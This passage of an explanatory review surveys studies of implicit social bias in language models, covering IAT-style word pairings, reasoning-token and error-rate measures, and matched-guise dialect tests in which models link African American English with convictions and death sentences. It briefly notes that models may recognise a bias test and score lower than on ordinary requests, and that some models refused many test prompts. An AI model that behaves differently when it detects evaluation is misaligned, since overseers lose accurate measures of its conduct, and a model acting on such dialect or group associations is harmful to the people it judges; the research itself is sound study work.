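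In the second test, the model continued passages about people from different groups, and the researchers measured how positive the text was. The average score was 0.34 for women and 0.29 for men, a small gap compared with the variation between passages. In the third, GPT-4 made yes-or-no decisions about a person in 70 scenarios. When the scenario stated the person's group, the answer was yes about 90 percent of the time for both women and men, and between 89 and 91 percent for each of five racial groups.

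These scores are close to neutral, in sharp contrast to the word-association results. It is hard to say how much of the difference arises because the word-association test hides its subject, since the tests also differ in other ways. The question about the unemployed people offers a neutral answer, and the yes-or-no decisions concern one person at a time. The word-association prompt offers only two names and no option such as "either". Nothing else in the prompt distinguishes Julia from Ben, so a model trying to divide the words sensibly can use little except the names' usual associations. A better comparison would give the direct and indirect tests the same possible answers.

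Bai and colleagues point out that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype, so they do not claim that the ideal score is zero. They recommend the test as a first sign of where to look for unfair decisions. They also built a matching test of decisions, which includes the wedding and management workshops.

### Newer models

Apsel and Jones repeated the test on models from late 2024 and 2025, using the fifteen stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. They compared results with and without reasoning, the text that some models write to work through a problem before answering. Llama has no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step. For OpenAI, they used two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it.

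| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

These figures look higher than those for the eight earlier models because they leave out the stereotypes on which those models had shown little bias. On the same fifteen stereotypes, GPT-4 averaged 0.55 and Claude 3 Opus 0.58 in the main version of the earlier study. So without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about the same as Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4.1 scored somewhat lower than GPT-4.

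Claude's drop with reasoning is the more informative of the two large drops because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas o3 may differ from GPT-4.1 in many other ways. Reasoning had the largest effect on the link between race and guilt, followed by the link between gender and careers, and the smallest effect on skin tone and weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that the first two are widely recognised as harmful stereotypes, while words such as "light" and "thin" have many ordinary uses.

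Apsel and Jones ran a second experiment to test whether reasoning weakens all associations. They used words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear near positive or negative ones, as in "restoring" peace or "causing" damage. The models tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model. This suggests that reasoning leaves associations in general intact and gives the values from alignment training more chance to affect the answer. The researchers did not examine the reasoning text, so they could not say at what point the answers changed. They also note that a model may have learned to do better on this kind of task without becoming fairer in others.

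Other studies have extended the test to more groups and languages. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most of the word tests they assigned more of the negative words to "transgender" and more of the positive ones to "cisgender". *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4 an IAT-style test in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish. Its age bias was strong in all five languages, while its scores in French were consistently low. Results from an English test may therefore not hold for users who write in another language.

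### When a model reviews its own answers

Early results suggested that models usually don't object to their own word pairings, even when their stated views are fairer. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 moderate its own answers, it flagged 17 percent of the word pairings about Islam, 3 percent of those about race and about sexual orientation, and none of those about the other 18 stereotypes.

This is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 can recognise a stereotype, because the check used OpenAI's moderation system, which covers harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A list that gives "wedding" to Julia and "office" to Ben contains none of these, so GPT-4 could have recognised the stereotype and still have been right not to flag the list.

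*Mind vs. Mouth* (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 complete statements involving gender and then judge the results. The models often disagreed with stereotyped statements they had just written.

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, gave GPT-4o the gender and career test. The model assigned all seven words about home and family to Sara and all seven about work to John, for a score of 1. When Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?", the model answered that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes, which might not be what the user wanted, and offered to revise the list. Hills ran the example more than ten times with similar results, and found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

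The models could therefore identify the stereotype once they had the list. This does not require any insight into how they produced it, since a model reads its earlier answer before it replies. The question also hints that something is wrong. Hills did not test whether the models would find similar faults in an even-handed list, or measure whether their revised lists scored lower. The example does show that knowing about a stereotype is not enough to keep a model from using it, since GPT-4o could name the problem when prompted but had not avoided it in its first answer.

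### Comparing models with people

Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with IAT scores. Their scores come from the words a model chooses, while IAT scores come from how fast people press keys. There is no agreed way to convert between them, so a model's score of 0.4 is not equivalent to an IAT D score of 0.4.

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, propose a method that works the same way for people and models. In a free association task, a person or model gets a cue word and replies with the words that come to mind. The researchers link each cue to its replies, such as "cat" to "dog" and "dog" to "bone", and these links form a network. They then simulate priming, the effect by which people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. In the simulation, a starting word receives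 activation, which spreads along the links. The more activation reaches another word, the closer the association between the two.

The calculation is the same for networks built from people's replies and from a model's, so the results are on the same scale. The method also does not require choosing between two names. Abramski and colleagues used it to examine gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party, and found that models resembled people in some respects and differed in others. Such a network describes typical associations rather than any one individual's, so it cannot show whether a model is more or less biased than a given person.

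Another approach is to give people and models tests that are as similar as possible. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, did this for Straattaal, Dutch street slang that borrows words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages. In an IAT, 83 Dutch speakers sorted slang words and standard Dutch words along with names such as Mohamed and Martijn. Their average D score was 0.99, which indicates a strong association between the slang and people from migrant families. The researchers then gave seven models a Dutch version of the word-association test, with 75 slang words and their standard equivalents.

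| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, are the newest models in any of these studies. Their high scores suggest that such associations have not faded as models have improved, but the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum, which may matter a good deal given Apsel and Jones's results. Model size had no consistent effect, and the smaller of the two Google Gemma models tested had the higher score.

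The models' scores fell when they were told to answer as someone who uses the slang, and rose when they were told to answer as someone who does not. Human users and non-users of Straattaal, by contrast, had similar D scores, 0.84 and 0.97, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison included only 20 users, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Oldenhof and colleagues asked people and models to rate the slang Straattaal and standard Dutch on scales for ethnicity, class, age and other traits. Most of the models gave openly stereotyped ratings, as the people did. Naming the slang and the ethnic groups in the word-association prompt also raised the scores, and the larger models came close to the maximum of 1. If alignment training had taught the models to hide the association between the slang and these groups, naming them should have lowered the scores.

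The association is also partly true. Straattaal did develop among young people from migrant families, so a high score may reflect knowledge of who uses the slang as well as prejudice against them. Ratings of the language itself are closer to a measure of attitude. When asked directly, people rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale.

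## Tests that measure errors and reasoning effort

The word-association prompt has no wrong answers. A model may assign "wedding" to Julia or to Ben, and the researcher looks at which name it tends to choose. The IAT gives people two rules in turn for sorting every item and measures how much more slowly they follow one rule than the other. Response time would be a poor measure for a model because it depends mostly on how much text the model writes and how busy the computers are. Researchers have instead measured how much a model writes before it answers, or how many mistakes it makes. Both methods keep the IAT's sorting rules, so they can show whether an association makes the task harder even when the prompt determines the right answer.

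### Counting reasoning tokens

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's reasoning as a substitute for reaction time. In their test of gender and careers, each prompt lists eight men's names, eight women's names, eight career words and eight family words, and gives a rule such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". The model must then categorize one name, such as Steve, as related to career or family. In the other condition, the rule links men with family and women with career.

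Lee and Lai ran ten tests of this kind on five models from 2025, with 20 wordings of the question and 12,920 prompts per model. They took most of the word lists from IATs. The table shows the difference in average token counts between the two conditions, in standard deviations. A positive number means the model wrote more when the rule went against the usual association.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
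|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant (three versions) | 0.64 to 0.72 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.43 | −0.45 to −0.32 |
| Men and women, career and family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
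| Men and women, maths and arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.74 |
| Men and women, science and arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| Mental and physical illness, temporary and permanent | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Young and old people, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the most consistent effects on the social tests. On average, it used 53 percent more tokens when the rule went against an association. For DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, the effects for race were small, and some were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lee and Lai count the age effect as significant in all five models, but for Qwen-3 8B the margin of error includes zero.

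The token counts are fairly repeatable. Lee and Lai ran nine of the tests on DeepSeek-R1 twice, and the gap for gender and careers was 37 tokens the first time and 32 the second. The age gap was less steady, at 9 tokens and then 25. For o3-mini, OpenAI's software reported counts only in multiples of 64. The average gap for gender and careers was 29 tokens, less than half of that, so comparing a single pair of answers would be of very little use.

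### Association or safety check

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on race and gender, using more tokens for stereotypical pairings. It used an average of 280 tokens to sort names when men were paired with careers and 213 when men were paired with family. Lee and Lai think Anthropic's safety training probably caused this by making the model reason longer about socially sensitive pairings. Safety training could have affected the other models' token counts too. If a model writes more because the topic triggers a check for harmful content, the extra tokens don't measure association.

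A safety check cannot explain the results for flowers and insects. Developers have no reason to make a model cautious about insects, no model refused these prompts, and all five wrote more when flowers went with unpleasant words. Lee and Lai also used a program that sorts text into themes by its vocabulary, and found that bias and stereotypes made up less than 4 percent of the reasoning text of each of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B. Yet all three wrote more when the rule went against a gender stereotype.

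Results for o3-mini are harder to judge because OpenAI does not release its reasoning text. The model used about 60 tokens on flowers or instruments when the rule fitted the usual association, but between 246 and 330 on race, so its token use clearly depended on the topic. It also refused 761 prompts, all about race, and 85 percent of these refusals came when the rule put Black names with pleasant words and White names with unpleasant ones. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main results because refusals tend to be longer. Including them raised o3-mini's race effects to about 0.8.

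Claude refused nearly half of the race prompts, and 84 percent of its refusals came when the rule paired Black names with unpleasant words. Bias was a theme in 88 percent of its reasoning, and the IAT came up often. Lee and Lai doubt that this explains the reversal, because the term "IAT" appeared in 1,231 answers under the rules that went against an association and only 441 under the rules that fitted one. But Claude refused about four in five of the race prompts with a stereotypical rule, so the term had far fewer answers to appear in. Among the race prompts Claude answered, their figures imply that it mentioned the IAT about 69 percent of the time under the stereotypical rule and 48 percent under the other. On race, then, Claude wrote more under the rule where it mentioned the IAT more often, as one would expect from a safety check.

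This does not settle the question for gender, where the reversal was larger. Claude refused only 13 of the gender prompts, and "IAT" appeared in two answers. Claude may have discussed stereotypes without naming the test, but Lee and Lai say the cause remains an open question. They also report almost the same race effects and margins of error for Claude when refusals are included. The similar margins are odd, because more than 2,700 extra answers should have narrowed them.

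For the other models, the extra text could plausibly come from a conflict between a first guess and the rule. *The First Impression Problem* (2026) reports that reasoning models form a preliminary answer as soon as they read a question, and tend to reflect too much when their later reasoning contradicts it. That research concerned reasoning tasks in general, but the same thing could happen if a model's first guess for Steve is "career" and the rule requires "family". The extra tokens would then be an indirect sign of the association that produced the first guess.

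According to The Decoder's *Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs of human-like reasoning*, a team at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati rejects reasoning length as a measure, arguing that little evidence connects it with the complexity of a problem. Lee and Lai reply in effect that every token requires computation, so the count measures how much computing the model did. This is true, but a model can use that computation to check the rule, repeat itself or comment on stereotypes. A difference in token counts shows that the model handled the two rules differently, but finding out why requires reading the reasoning. The difference does not show that any answer was biased, since a model can write three times as much about Steve and still put him in the right category.

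### Counting mistakes

The other substitute is the error rate. If an association interferes with a rule, a model should break the rule more often when the rule goes against the association. But models also refuse prompts or answer in the wrong format, and a researcher who counts these responses as mistakes may find interference where there is none.

Suppose a model sorts 78 of 80 words correctly under a stereotypical rule. Under the opposite rule, it refuses 10 prompts and sorts 68 of the remaining 70 correctly. Counting refusals as mistakes gives 97.5 percent correct against 85 percent, which looks like strong interference. Excluding refusals gives 97.5 and 97.1 percent.

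Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, estimate the two things separately. The first stage estimates how likely the model is to give a valid answer, and the second estimates how likely a valid answer is to be correct. Interference is the difference between the two rules in the second stage:

ΔP = P(correct, stereotypical rule) − P(correct, opposite rule)

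Each prompt showed one word and two pairs of categories, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and the model had to choose a pair by answering A or B. For a career word, the correct answer was the pair that included Career. Each test had 80 words, and each model saw every word once with the stereotypical pairs and once with the pairs swapped. The statistical method accounted for some words being harder than others.

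GPT-5 gave 75 valid answers out of 80 in every condition, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 79 or 80, so refusals had almost no effect on the results. The table shows the estimated interference and the range that contains it with 95 percent probability under the researchers' statistical model.

| Model | Gender and careers | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
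| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

Claude's 0.086 amounts to about seven extra mistakes in 80 words, and Gemini's 0.017 to one or two. When Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the labels showing which rule applied to which answer, Claude's figure fell to about 0.004, so the seven mistakes are unlikely to be due to chance. But they ran each prompt only once and did not test other wordings, and more runs or different wordings could change such small numbers.

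Cohen and Kincaid suggest that alignment training, training data or other technical differences may explain why the models differ. Reasoning may also explain it, because they used each model's default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer and Claude Sonnet 4 does not. The experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from differences in the models' associations.

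An error count also misses any association too weak to cause a mistake. People who make no errors on an IAT can still be slower under one rule, but a model that answers every prompt correctly scores zero on this test whatever associations it has. GPT-5's result is therefore good evidence that it can follow a rule that goes against a stereotype, but weak evidence that it has no stereotype. Counting tokens might still reveal a difference. The two measures can also give opposite results. On gender and careers, Claude Sonnet 4 made more mistakes under the rule that went against the stereotype, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote less under that rule.

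### How reasoning changes word pairings

If reasoning helps a model follow a rule, it might also change what the model does when there is no rule. Apsel and Jones tested this with the word-association prompt in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They expected reasoning to weaken learned associations of every kind, based on earlier research on artificial grammars. In those experiments, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. People do this quite well by feel but worse when they have to explain their reasoning, and language models also do worse when they reason step by step. If stereotypes come from the same kind of pattern learning, reasoning should weaken them too.

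In the first experiment, the average scores of Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's models dropped, but the changes varied widely by topic. Claude's score for gender and careers fell from 0.995 to 0.028, while its score for skin tone stayed at 0.998. Its score for gender and power fell from 0.70 to −0.25, meaning that it now tended to pair women's names with words such as "dominant". Its score for weight went from −0.13 to −0.72, a stronger tendency to pair "fat" with pleasant words.

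Negative scores offset positive ones in an average, which can make a model look more even-handed than it is. The absolute values of Claude's fifteen topic scores averaged 0.61 without reasoning and 0.32 with it. That drop is still large, but smaller than the drop from 0.59 to 0.18 in the ordinary averages.

Reasoning did not always help. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored higher for age than GPT-4.1, at 0.75 against 0.47. Gemini's score changed significantly only for age, from 0.87 to 0.10. None of Llama's scores changed by more than 0.05, but this is weak evidence about reasoning because the step-by-step prompt also told the model not to include any additional text, which left it almost no room to reason.

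For the second experiment, Apsel and Jones chose four neutral words that tend to appear in positive contexts ("provide", "gain", "guarantee" and "restore") and four that tend to appear in negative ones ("cause", "commit", "peddle" and "ease"). They first asked the models to rate, without reasoning, how pleasant each word was, and found no significant difference between the two sets. With only four words in each set, this check could have missed a real difference, and Claude's ratings came fairly close to showing one.

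The models then chose between a word from each set, such as "restore" or "cause", for every item in a list that included "joy", "sunshine", "greed" and "nightmares". They had rated the two sets alike but paired them with the items differently, so they showed a dissociation for these words too. Reasoning did not reduce the dissociation, and the scores of Claude and the OpenAI models rose slightly.

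Apsel and Jones attribute the contrast to alignment training, which discourages stereotypes about race and gender but not the association of "restore" with "joy". Reasoning may bring the trained values into the answer from the start, or the model may first reach a stereotyped answer and then replace it.

The explanation fits the results, but the second experiment supports it only weakly because it was a single test with eight words. Five of the fifteen social topics in the first experiment also showed no significant change when Apsel and Jones combined the models, so one more unchanged score does not prove that reasoning leaves all associations unrelated to social groups unchanged. The drops could also come from models recognising the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised Lee and Lai's task as an IAT. If Claude Opus 4.1 does the same with the word-association prompt, its lower scores may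 not carry over to requests that don't look like a test.

Other evidence also suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the model. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave five openly available models the Bias Benchmark for QA, the set of questions about social groups on which GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the answers more biased in some models and less biased in others. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Another model, Llama 3 70B, judged which reasoning was biased, and any mistakes it made would tend to lower the correlation.

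Rajwal and colleagues then inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompts, and all five models gave less biased answers. Biased reasoning had the opposite effect. The text a model reasons from can therefore change its answer, but reasoning that looks fair does not guarantee a fair answer.

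## Judging speakers by their dialect

Nearly all the tests so far have put names or group labels in the prompt, which can reveal the test's purpose. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised Lee and Lai's task as an IAT. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups, have a method that avoids both names and labels.

### The matched-guise test

In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues reported an experiment from Montreal. Students listened to recordings of people reading the same passage in English and in French, and rated each speaker's personality. The students did not know that each speaker was bilingual and read the passage twice, once in each language or "guise". The voice and the message were the same, so any difference between a speaker's two ratings had to come from the students' attitudes to the languages and the people who speak them.

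A matched-guise test asks listeners about one speaker without mentioning the speaker's group. Their ratings directly measure their opinion of the speaker and indirectly measure their attitude to French or English Canadians. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 study that applied the same idea outside the laboratory. One speaker phoned the same landlords in three dialects and, in mainly White areas, got far fewer appointments when using African American or Chicano English.

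### Tweets in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, and a translation of each into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", where "be" marks something that happens regularly. The translation begins "I am so happy". Because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things, they repeated the experiment with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and got broadly the same results.

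They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as one beginning "A person who says" and ending "tends to be". They then read off the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. For the paired tweets, the score of an adjective x is

q(x) = average over all pairs of log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after one tweet in African American English and 1 percent after its translation. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. If the probability is 1 percent after both tweets in a second pair, the logarithm is 0, and the score, which is the average of the two logarithms, is about 0.35. A positive score means the model links the adjective more with African American English. The random draw that normally picks the next word has no effect on this score. OpenAI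 revealed only GPT-4's five highest probabilities, so the researchers had to estimate the rest.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which people picked from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. Other psychologists repeated the survey in 2012. Of the words that Hofmann and colleagues could use with every model, people in 1933 most often chose "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid" for African Americans. In 2012 the top five were "loud", "loyal", "musical", "religious" and "aggressive".

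For comparison, the researchers also gave the models sentences that named a person's race, for example with the phrase "who is black". *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, lists the five adjectives with the highest scores for each model.

| Model | Race in the prompt | Dialect in the prompt |
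|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
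| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues scored the adjectives using people's ratings of how favourable each one is. The models' adjectives for speakers of the dialect were more negative than those from any of the surveys, including the one from 1933. When the race was named, every model except GPT-2 gave adjectives more positive than those from any survey. The gap between judgements of the dialect and of the named race was widest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models in the study trained on human feedback.

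The comparison with 1933 is inexact because the surveys asked people openly about African Americans, while the dialect test is indirect. Nobody knows what a matched-guise test would have found in 1933. The scores also measure relative change, so an adjective can top the list because its probability doubled, even if it remains unlikely. The lists therefore show the direction of the association better than its strength.

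### Jobs, convictions and sentences

Hofmann and colleagues used the same method to match speakers with 84 occupations. Psychologist, professor and economist had some of the weakest links with African American English. Cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest, along with singer, musician and comedian. Overall, the more strongly the models linked a job with the dialect, the less prestige Americans gave it in a 2012 survey. This result comes mainly from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The relationship was not statistically significant in GPT-3.5, and the researchers could not test it in GPT-4.

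They also set up two kinds of hypothetical trial. In one, the prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement, and had the model continue with "acquitted" or "convicted". In the other, the person had committed first-degree murder and the choice was between "life" and "death". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two words, after correcting for how likely each was without a tweet. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended in a conviction or a death sentence.

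| Model | Convicted, African American English | Convicted, Standard American English | Death, African American English | Death, Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |

In these absolute decisions, the model judges one defendant at a time. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 for yes-or-no decisions about people whose race the prompt stated, it treated racial groups almost equally. The tasks differ, but together the results suggest that a test that states a person's race can miss an effect of dialect.

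The tweets had nothing to do with crime, so they gave a model no good reason to convict anyone. Hofmann and colleagues left out all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. Evidence about the case could make that effect much smaller, so the figures do not measure how often dialect would change a real legal tool's decision.

### Later models

The newest model in that study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to three later models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When they saw one tweet at a time, they rated the Standard American English tweets more favourably on almost every trait. Most differences were small to moderate. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard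 deviations for articulation and under 0.2 for determination.

The gap generally grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring, where a model may rank applicants against each other. But the models were rating the tweet, not the person who wrote it. A low rating for articulation may be an opinion about grammar, so it is weaker evidence of a stereotype than a link between the dialect and laziness.

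Abdullah and Orji stayed closer to the original method. They gave ten openly available models 260 sentences in African American English, Standard American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them. The prompts asked the models to judge the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The models assigned unfavourable adjectives about 17 percent higher probability for African American English than for Standard American English, and favourable adjectives about 11 percent lower probability. The differences between dialects were only modestly larger than those between trivial descriptions, such as a person who likes red and a person who likes blue.

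Abdullah and Orji's figures show little sign that the models penalise speakers of Nigerian Standard English as neighbours and roommates. Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models do, because the average score over all adjectives was negative. But that average combines favourable and unfavourable adjectives, and it was negative mainly because unfavourable ones became less likely with Nigerian Standard English.

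### Naming a dialect

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven regional varieties such as Bavarian and Low German. It pairs 50 Wikipedia passages in each variety with standard German translations. Each prompt presents a dialect writer and a standard German writer, and the model assigns adjectives such as "scholarly" and "illiterate" to them in a version of the word-association test.

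In a separate task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a decision comparing them, such as who should visit a job-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and who should visit one hiring farmworkers. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking dialect with a lack of education in the adjective task and 0.91 in the decision task. A score of 0.91 means it made the stereotypical choice about 19 times out of 20.

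The two tasks sometimes gave different results. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' decisions matched this view, but in the adjective task nine of the fourteen significant results linked dialect with unfriendliness. The comparison was also more obvious than in Lambert's experiment, because the model saw both texts at once and had little else to base a choice on.

Bui and colleagues then replaced the passages with descriptions, such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect", which usually increased the bias. In the decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons differed significantly, and 88 percent of those showed more bias when the prompt named the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had found the reverse when they named a race. Bui and colleagues point out that developers' safety work often focuses on racism and sexism and largely overlooks dialect, which would explain the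 contrast.

Kondapally and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their label for African American English refers to race, but it reduced the bias only in Llama and DeepSeek, and only when the models received one tweet at a time. When the models received both tweets together, the label increased the bias in DeepSeek and the OpenAI model.

### Direct and indirect results for Dutch slang

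Naming the slang also raised the models' scores in Oldenhof and colleagues' study of Straattaal. Their indirect test used people's names, so it was not a matched-guise test, but direct and indirect results can be compared in people and in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On a 100-point scale from "without migration background" to "with migration background", people rated Straattaal 45 points higher than standard Dutch. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the difference was about 50 points. These direct ratings correlated with the indirect scores at .58 in the models but only .19 in people, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The models' correlation was higher when the word-association prompt named the slang and the ethnic groups. The paper gives it as .67 in one place and .73 in another.

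Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that a model draws on the same learned associations for both tasks, while people may use partly separate processes. There is also a statistical reason to expect a higher correlation in the models. Each model's score was an average over many runs, and the models' scores varied widely, with Qwen3 30B lowest on both measures. The human correlation was across individuals, whose IAT scores are noisy, and most of them had high scores.

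The researchers also gave the word-association test to 40 people. In 100 of 160 tests, people assigned every word according to the stereotype, which suggests they had worked out the pattern and applied it deliberately. An indirect test therefore does not always measure an automatic response.

People and models differed more when they directly rated whether the language was good or bad. People rated standard Dutch 44 points higher than Straattaal, while GPT-5.1 rated it 10 points higher and Claude 6. The models' averages include runs in which the prompt told them to answer as Straattaal users, and in those runs they rated the slang above standard Dutch, so their smaller gaps need not mean that they were hiding a negative opinion.

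### Whether models are reacting to errors

One objection to these studies is that "cus" and "feelin" look like spelling mistakes, and a model may link mistakes with ignorance regardless of who makes them. The translations also change more than grammar. One sample tweet contains a form of the N-word, which the translation replaces with "guy", and the original word alone could make "rude" more likely.

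Hofmann and colleagues tested the objection by comparing African American English with other departures from standard English. They measured stereotype strength, the average score of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. Results can be compared only within each type of text.

| Type of text | Version | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | African American English | 0.097 |
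| Tweets | Standard American English with random errors | 0.048 |
| Short phrases | "finna", as in "she finna help" | 0.070 |
| Short phrases | "fixin to", a Southern equivalent | 0.033 |
| Short phrases | "he am going", an invented error | −0.005 |
| Stories | African American English | 0.029 |
| Stories | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories | Indian English | 0.006 |

Random errors produced about half the effect of the real dialect, so the objection is partly right. Hofmann and colleagues note that some random errors resemble features of the dialect, such as a missing "is". But the text with errors was much harder for the models to predict than the dialect. If unfamiliar text were the whole cause, the errors should have had the larger effect. The result for "finna" also shows that the effect does not depend on offensive words. These controls covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so it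 is unclear whether the same holds for GPT-4.

Bui and colleagues ran a similar check on their ten models by randomly altering about half the words in the standard German passages. For every trait except friendliness, all the models showed more bias against the real dialects than against the altered text. The topic of the passage made little difference.

Abdullah and Orji found more support for the objection. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. Across the dialects, perplexity had a correlation of .92 with the increase in unfavourable adjectives. But their averages show that this correlation is based on only four points, one for each variety of English. With so few points, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

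The adjectives also differed between dialects. For prospective tenants, the probability of "unstable" rose most with African American English, and that of "corrupt" rose most with Nigerian Pidgin. For neighbours, Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign". A general bias against errors would not explain such specific differences. However, Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" by similar amounts, and on average it made both favourable and unfavourable adjectives more likely. Some of the apparent stereotyping of Pidgin speakers may therefore come from the models' difficulty with the text. African American English made favourable adjectives less likely and unfavourable ones more likely, which difficulty alone would not explain.

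## Decisions that contain a hidden choice

Some indirect tests give a model tasks that companies already give it, such as choosing whom to interview or assigning people to jobs. Each question concerns only one or two people, and a researcher can see a preference between groups by counting the answers to many questions.

### How the design works

The task should have no right answer, so that a consistent choice can only come from the feature being tested. As with the CVs headed Claire and Mark, the researcher swaps both the names and the order, so a model with no preference between men and women will choose the woman in about 50 percent of trials.

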